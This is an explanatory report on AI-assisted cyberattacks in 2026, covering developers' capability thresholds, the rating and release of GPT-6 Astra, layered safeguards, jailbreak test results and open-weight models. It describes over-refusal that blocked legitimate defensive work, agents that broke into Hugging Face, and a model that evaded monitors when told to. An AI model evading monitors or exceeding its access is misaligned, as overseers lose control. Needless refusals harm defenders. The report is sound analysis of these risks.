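By monitoring accounts, AI developers can see what a user asked for and what the model did, which is how Anthropic could estimate the agent's share of the work. They may know less about what happened on the victim's network or who was using a reseller's account. They also count only the misuse they detect. Google's catalogue of attempted misuse has much the same limits.

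The largest gap in developers' misuse reports concerns open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can run it on a private machine, with no account for the developer to monitor or ban. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst there, told a conference in November that older open models had worked well enough for many attackers. A developer could therefore see misuse of its own service fall while AI-assisted attacks rose elsewhere. Reports like Anthropic's are good evidence of what attackers can do with a particular model, but a poor basis for estimating how many attackers use AI.

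Incident responders examine logs, malicious files and system changes on victims' computers, so they can find attacks that used an open-weight model. They seldom have the attacker's conversation with the model, although CrowdStrike evidently learned enough about the Argentine case to describe the instructions. Their records also leave out victims who never notice an intrusion, never call for help or cannot find a firm with time to take the case.

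Regulators can collect reports from companies that never hired an investigator, because the law requires disclosure. But Japan's figures come from a law about personal data, so they might not include the theft of a product design or a factory shutdown. A company that must report within days may also not yet know how the attacker got in, let alone whether an AI model helped.

Police and intelligence agencies can combine victims' reports with evidence from the attackers' own systems, which gives a fuller picture of individual campaigns. The FBI, for example, describes scripts that it found on infrastructure the attackers used. But agencies keep many details secret to protect their investigations, so outsiders have difficulty checking their conclusions.

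### Telling whether AI was involved

An exploit carries no reliable mark of who or what wrote it. The same program could come from a person, a model or a public website, and it would affect the victim in the same way.

Investigators look for behaviour that suggests an AI agent. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly discovered passwords as common signs. A burst of traffic alone proves little, because ordinary automated tools have long scanned networks quickly. Rapid adaptation is better evidence, though a skilled programmer could automate some of that too.

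Some attacks leave the name of a tool in the victim's logs, but attackers can change or fake that name. An internet address that an attacker used in October may belong to a legitimate business by December. Johnson also reports that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target. Investigators have traditionally identified groups by the tools they reuse, so custom malware makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack, even when it is clear that the attacker used AI.

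AI-assisted attacks could also become harder to identify. AI-driven attacks currently leave many traces because the agents try many approaches, but the NCSC warns that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth. The number of attacks that investigators identify could fall because attackers have become better at hiding, or rise because investigators have learned what to look for.

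### From more reports to an effect of AI

Attacks very probably increased in autumn 2026. Japan's regulator, the NCSC and most of the surveyed firms all found a rise, using different kinds of evidence. AI was clearly part of some attacks, but this doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused, because some attackers would have broken in without it, perhaps more slowly.

The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether AI increased the number of victims. An AI agent might have attacked a neglected server that no person would have bothered with, or it might have attacked one that a person would have reached a week later. Both would count as AI-assisted attacks, but only the first would add to the number of victims. Measuring the effect would require an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI, and none of the autumn figures includes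 one.

AI can also lead to more attacks even when the attackers don't use it. Defenders who use AI to find more flaws also publish more patches, and ordinary hackers learn from those patches about flaws in systems that nobody has updated yet.

Disruption is an even poorer measure of attacks. In October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. US officials attributed most of the autumn's widespread outages to technical problems. Johnson notes that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages.

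## Capability thresholds and what they trigger

Breach reports come only after the damage is done, so AI developers tie their precautions to what a model can do in tests. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer has committed to stronger protections. The developer tests new models against the threshold and must put the protections in place once a model reaches it, or once the tests can't rule out that it has. Writing the rule down early helps because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to release it.

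### Choosing what to measure

Developers could instead base thresholds on training compute (the computing power used to build a model) or on risk. Compute is the easiest to check, but models trained with more of it are not always more dangerous. Risk is the real concern, but a risk threshold requires a reliable estimate of future harm, and estimates like those of Murray and colleagues are still too uncertain for that. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), capability thresholds have become the most common choice because capability is a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

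The Frontier Model Forum's member firms have largely settled on two abilities as thresholds: helping people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every firm also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. Few thresholds cover help for expert attackers, such as government hacking groups, though the Forum accepts that these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

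A single test rarely shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together. It also admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### What OpenAI's two levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

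A model is rated High if it removes an obstacle that has kept attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
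- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way to attack a well-defended target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

OpenAI reasons that a High model would add to existing dangers, while a Critical one could create an unprecedented one, so the requirements begin at different times. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and safeguards against unsanctioned action before using it widely inside the company. It must also meet a security standard while developing the model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The company must halt further development until it has specified what protection would be adequate at that level.

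To rate a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available scaffolds, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can order a closer study. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

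### Where other developers draw the line

The other large developers describe similar dangers in quite different terms. The wording paraphrased here was in force in January 2026. The benchmarks are public ones that the Frontier Model Forum found in the firms' own reports, though the firms also use private tests.

| Developer | Ability that crosses the line | Public benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
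| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond what public tools offer, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Cybench, CTIBench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains | CyberGym, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |
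| Meta | Takes over a well-protected company network without human help, or exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them | CyberSecEval 4, Cybench |
| Microsoft (its highest level) | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts mount new kinds of attack on hardened targets | SecBench |

Crossing any of these thresholds has broadly the same consequence. If the model could enable serious harm without further safeguards, the developer adds them and may also restrict development or release.

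The differences in wording could still lead to different decisions about the same model. Amazon's threshold assumes an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, so a model that helped only experts might not cross it but could reach Microsoft's highest level. Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to apply from test results alone, because it requires an estimate of the expected harm. Meta's is the most concrete. Its example is a fully patched network protected by multi-factor authentication, which a tester could build.

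The public benchmarks are fairly weak evidence for any of these thresholds. SWE-bench Verified, the only one listed for Google DeepMind, tests general software engineering and involves no attacks.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice.

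That was enough for OpenAI to act, although it was not yet a finding that Astra was Critical. OpenAI moved Astra's riskier work into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's parameters, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

These measures slowed development considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the largest planned training run was on hold. That run resumed on 28 August. Some of the delay came from a separate two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

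OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra, even though its framework calls for a full halt until the company has specified protections good enough for a Critical model. The partial pause is defensible, because in August the rating was still uncertain and OpenAI was writing stricter rules as it went. But it also shows how unprepared the company was for a Critical model. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, yet eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached it, the company was still planning a revision.

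On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. A smaller group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not given a release date before it slowed down.

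### The evidence behind the rating

OpenAI based the designation on all the evidence together and did not name a decisive result. Some of the results support it much better than others.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence of its ability to exploit flaws, because the model may have memorized some of the answers. In one task described in the OpenAI system card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The version of ExploitBench with newer flaws is better evidence, because Astra found and used two zero-days while attempting it.

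OpenAI also built a test called Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses in its own systems, including tools that restrict what a program can reach. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. This result matters for unsanctioned action as well as misuse, because a model with these skills is harder to contain while still in development. The company notes that its security does not depend on these tools alone.

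The most direct evidence was Astra's unaided attacks on a major browser and an operating system, which closely match the first condition for Critical. Irregular's tests covered a wider range of products. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Astra solved none against a fully hardened target. The two products that Astra broke without help were important and well defended, but the condition specifies "many", so OpenAI had to judge how far the ability would extend to other systems.

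The second condition, about planning and completing an attack from a broad goal, had less public evidence behind it in September. AISI's December tests on Zero Energy provided some. Both Astra models took over the network, while Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never did. AISI, a government body, therefore found a large gap in ability where OpenAI had drawn its line. The result supports the second condition but doesn't fully establish it, because the models had extra initial access and faced no human defenders. It also came three months after Astra's release, too late to affect the release decision.

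OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes another round of evaluations for Critical cyber ability. OpenAI would struggle to justify a lower rating for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, since the newer model took over Zero Energy in about a third of the time. But a second Critical model need not cause a similar delay, because the framework lets OpenAI reuse safeguards it has already tested.

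### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The model's record of finding zero-days and combining exploits fits the wording of Anthropic's threshold well.

That wording doesn't require Anthropic to withhold a model, though. It describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, which could mean limited access or a general release with better refusals and monitoring. Anthropic's decision therefore looks like a judgement about a particular model rather than an automatic result of crossing the threshold. Five months later, OpenAI chose general release for a model it had placed at its highest level. Such thresholds can force a company to prepare, but they leave it a lot of freedom over who gets the model.

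### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Most of these commitments began as voluntary, and the law now covers some of the same practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both and said that some of its internal practices go beyond current law.

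OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its processes for complying with these laws to models that the company has released. It applies them to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Astra was unreleased in August, so the slowdown seems to have depended mainly on OpenAI's own policy. The company also notified the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

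A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and OpenAI has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

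### Can developers grade themselves?

Critics object that the company that profits from a model also decides how dangerous it is. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of insiders, and management can overrule it. Outsiders test a model's abilities when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

Doubts about OpenAI's internal arrangements grew in August, when TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, and neither shows that the tests became worse.

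Astra's rating does not fit the critics' argument well, because OpenAI gave its own product the most severe rating available and accepted a delay. That rating also advertises the model's power, so awarding it may not have taken much courage. Outside scrutiny matters more for the next judgement, whether the safeguards are good enough, because a lenient answer lets the company start selling. OpenAI's framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard. Its 1 September announcement gave test results, including how often Astra refused attempts to misuse it, but no score that would have stopped the release.

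On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. It should make weak safeguards harder to overlook, though it began more than two months after Astra's release.

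### How hardened is "hardened"?

The thresholds depend on terms that developers can interpret loosely. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that firms have no shared definition of "significant" help and little agreement on best security practice. In OpenAI's browser test, even the company's experts at first misjudged how well defended their copy of the browser was, so two companies could easily disagree about whether a model had beaten a "hardened" system.

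A precise rule would also have problems. Suppose OpenAI had defined Critical in May as reaching the top tier on 90% of ExploitBench's flaws. Astra would have crossed that line, though perhaps partly from memory, and the benchmark was saturated by September. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level because models had become too good at them. Broad wording lasts longer, and developers could keep it while publishing the specific systems, defences and scores they will count as evidence for the next model.

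The rule about acting when a level cannot be ruled out also makes vague terms less of a problem. In August, OpenAI did not need to settle what "many" meant before it began to protect Astra, because the uncertainty was itself a reason to act.

Another weakness is that thresholds apply to one model at a time. The Forum leaves open how to treat a model that gives modest help to each of a great many attackers. The autumn's AI-assisted attacks used familiar methods, so a model can evidently add to that kind of harm while staying far below OpenAI's Critical level.

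### Releasing a model at the top level

OpenAI sells Astra even though the model has reached a level of capability the company defines as extremely dangerous. OpenAI argues that the rating measures what a model can do without safeguards, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. On this view, Astra with its protections can be safer to release than a weaker model with poor ones.

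The reasoning is sound, but it requires safeguards that work very well, and OpenAI's own tests give some cause for concern. The *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitors read for signs of trouble. This makes Astra, which OpenAI has released, harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Without such instructions, it broke security restrictions less often than Sol did.

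Keeping Astra in-house would have prevented most misuse by outsiders but not unsanctioned action. It would also have denied defenders a strong tool for finding flaws. Delaying release is more attractive if competitors are far behind, because defenders then have extra weeks to patch before attackers have anything similar.

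## Safeguards on models offered as a service

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request and answer passes through systems it controls. OpenAI relied on this control when it released Astra, as did Anthropic in June for Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of a model whose less restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to selected partners. Both companies layer several safeguards because each safeguard misses things that another may catch.

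### One request through the layers

Either a security tester or an attacker could ask a hosted model for a program that proves a flaw in file-server software is exploitable.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the model can consider the whole conversation, including any files or tool results. OpenAI also trains its models on simulated agent tasks, because an agent can do harm through its actions without writing anything objectionable. But an attacker can falsely claim to have a server owner's permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 did.

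The next safeguard is the *classifier*, a separate model that labels content as allowed or harmful. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to pick out those about cybersecurity or biology. A slower reasoning model then classifies the kind of help the user is getting and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. For ordinary users, the blocked categories include large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains. The slower model does not check conversations that the fast classifier misses.

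Some classifiers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces an answer. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful output, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Examining activations might catch a harmful request whose wording looks innocent. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one, and it uses them only where the risk is higher.

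Anthropic can use a classifier to add instructions that steer the model's answer instead of ending the conversation. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Safeguards can also depend on the user's history. OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher risk, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. It would then probably refuse the file-server request, whoever sent it. History is less useful for judging new accounts, which have none, and stolen accounts, which may have a clean one.

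OpenAI also recognises that a user can combine individually permissible steps across conversations, accounts and products into something harmful, so it has given its monitors more context about high-risk users. It still can't see what the same person does with another company's model. Monitoring across conversations also requires stored records. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for approved security professionals, generally requires them to let Anthropic retain their data.

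The last layer of safeguards is enforcement against accounts. OpenAI may send a suspicious account to automated review and sometimes to a person, then restrict it, refer the user to its vetted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on its models can label requests by end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. Anthropic has promised to notify US government bodies of significant patterns of misuse. Reviewers can consider more evidence than a classifier applied to one message, but the user may already have the exploit by the time they review the account.

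### Where Anthropic draws the line

Classifiers need a policy to enforce. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed one for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
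| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could evade their security software. Anthropic prohibits this work because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do.

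The limit on finding vulnerabilities depends on what competing models can do, so it changes as they improve. By September, all users could use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless, a practice it calls a *safety margin*. A classifier set to block only clearly harmful requests will misclassify some of them and let them through, so Anthropic sets its classifier to also block requests that fall well short of clearly harmful. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model.

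### How well the safeguards hold up

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests left out the classifiers that protect the public version, so the complete system should do better. However, the comparison favors Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so training on familiar attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's score.

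The improvement seems to be in resisting jailbreaks rather than handling ordinary requests. On cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than Sol's (0.970 versus 0.983, out of 1).

A 91.5% refusal rate would be weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and most users don't write prompts as effective as these, but a developer still needs to notice repeated attempts as well as refuse harmful requests.

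Anthropic reported different kinds of tests for Fable 5. According to SC Media, the safeguards blocked every offensive task when the testers did not specifically try to evade them. In automated attacks that ran for 400 turns and could backtrack after a block, 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. Each request was a single message, so the result is limited evidence of how the safeguards perform on long agent tasks.

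Anthropic's 5.4% and the 8.5% of prompts that got past Astra can't be used to rank the two models, because OpenAI used fixed prompts and removed the outer safeguards, while Anthropic's attacks could adapt to blocks.

Independent testing is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AISI had found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. Jailbreaks had become slower to find, at least for biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat one system and more than seven hours to defeat another released six months later. Progress was much more limited in other areas.

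The Decoder reports that AISI later developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The result also predates the activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, so it is a poor guide to Astra.

The number of hours an expert takes to find a jailbreak is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. A novice would need longer to find the same jailbreak, but someone who gets a working one from another person may need only minutes. However, developers of hosted models can fix a known jailbreak for all their users at once.

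More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting jailbreaks. AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, and that the developer's effort seemed to matter most. OpenAI used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, for just one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer led to working exploits on ExploitBench. Four outside firms, which could see which layer of safeguards had blocked their attempts, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

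### How serious is a jailbreak?

Fable 5 went offline three days after its release because of a disagreement over the severity of a safeguard bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

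Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would now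 score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

Measuring what a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools is sensible, but it favors developers. If several companies' models share a weakness, each company can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing new.

### Why cyber is harder to guard than biology

AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for harmful purposes other than biological misuse. One explanation is that companies have put more work into biological safeguards. AISI also suggests that a category with fewer legitimate uses is easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without hurting legitimate users.

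A request for help making a biological virus more dangerous has few innocent explanations, whereas penetration testers write exploits as part of their job. Much of biology is also dual use, and developers have blocked too many legitimate requests there as well. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. But anyone who writes software or runs a network may have a good reason to ask about security, so the number of people with legitimate questions is very large.

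Cyberattacks also break down into steps that look like ordinary work. Administrators routinely read code, list the machines on a network and check what an account can access. Biological work has separate steps too, but OpenAI expects that somebody trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way, which gives safeguards more chances to intervene. An exploit can be ready to use as soon as the model has written it and is trivial to copy, so a single answer that the safeguards miss can do more damage.

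### When attackers are rare

A classifier with a low error rate can still block far more honest users than attackers. In a hypothetical month, a million people ask a model about security, and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers and 1% of the honest users would block 99 attackers and 9,999 honest users.

| Group | Users | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 | 1 |
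| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one in 102 blocked users is an attacker. In general, if attackers make up a share $b$ of users, and the classifier blocks a share $s$ of attackers and $f$ of honest users, then

$$P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, even a small $f$ dominates the result. In this example, half of the blocked users would be attackers only if the classifier blocked about one honest user in 10,000.

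Now suppose the developer widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches the last attacker but blocks 5% of honest users. Stopping that one attacker means blocking about 40,000 more honest users. This could still be worthwhile if the attacker would otherwise shut down a hospital, but not if a free tool would have given the attacker the same help.

A second check can reduce the number of honest users blocked. Suppose a slower model reviews everyone the original classifier flagged, clears 95% of the honest users and keeps 98% of the attackers blocked. That leaves about 500 honest users and 97 attackers blocked, so roughly one blocked user in six is an attacker. OpenAI's two-stage system can benefit in the same way if its second stage doesn't just repeat the first stage's mistakes.

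The error rate also matters more to heavy users. If a classifier blocks 1% of legitimate requests, an analyst who makes 100 requests in a day has a 63% chance of at least one block, assuming the errors are independent. Monitoring accounts for repeated suspicious requests can help, but it may also flag penetration testers, who routinely make such requests for their work.

### What blocking costs defenders

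The clearest case of safeguards hindering defenders came in July, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI agents that had been running with reduced restrictions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's account. Its investigators tried to analyse their logs with commercial AI models, which meant submitting many real attack commands and exploits. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

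Hugging Face continued the investigation despite the blocking by switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. A hospital or small business might not have had the skill or hardware to do the same.

Other reports suggest that the problem was common. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 diverted routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's own policy classes incident response as benign. Willison, a software developer, could not get Fable 5 to proofread an article about the Hugging Face attack. These reports are anecdotal and don't show what share of legitimate security requests developers block.

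In OpenAI's tests with standard safeguards, Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits and Astra completed 2.4%. Defenders use these exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. With the settings for approved defenders, Sol completed 90% and Astra 92%. Most of the blocks under standard safeguards were deliberate policy rather than classifier errors, so a more accurate classifier enforcing the same policy would not remove them.

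The layers also block different things. OpenAI removes the outer safeguards from Sol for approved defenders, and this accounted for most of the increase in completed requests for proof-of-concept exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that on a harder set of requests, involving tasks such as exploit chains and bypassing logins, removing the outer safeguards raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to reach 95%.

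The developers accept much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". At Astra's release, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Its main answer is vetted access, which Anthropic also offers, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks. Anthropic defends Fable 5's wide margin as necessary to make the model's other abilities widely available. It says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5.

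In coding tests, Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Willison argues that these restrictions may be making people less safe, because open-weight models from China appear to have none of them. This criticism is fair when a safeguard blocks something that an open model does equally well, but weaker for abilities found only in the strongest hosted models, which attackers cannot download.

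## Models whose weights are public

How soon attackers get those abilities depends on the developers who publish their models' *weights*, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai.

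### What a developer gives up

Classifiers, account monitoring and bans have no effect on a copy that runs on somebody else's machine. Trained refusals do travel with the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If it learns of a weakness in the safeguards, it can release a better version, but the old copies will keep circulating. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. By contrast, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June after researchers bypassed its safeguards, and brought it back with a new classifier.

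Some recent open-weight models were released with weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

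Other developers put more work into refusals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These refusals should deter casual misuse, but they won't stop someone who can retrain the model.

### What users gain

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. This is useful in security work because a company searching its software for flaws may not want anyone else to see the code or learn about unpatched flaws. The organisation can also adapt the model to its own systems, and nobody else can later change or withdraw its copy. Customers of Fable 5 did not have this protection when Anthropic suspended the model. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after hosted models had blocked the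 work.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI calculates that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small organisations check old code that rarely gets a security review, but they help attackers just as much.

Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, is possible only with access to the weights. Public weights also let outsiders repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A hosted model may change under the same name, as Mythos Preview did between two of AISI's tests.

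### How far behind are they?

To measure the lag, AISI gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the closed model that performed about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their releases. In internal tests, it found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones. In July 2026, it put the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested.

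The two ends of the July estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the multi-step ranges, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
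| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" range | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. But they are closer to a real intrusion, so the longer lag on them may better indicate what an unskilled attacker could achieve. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

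### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

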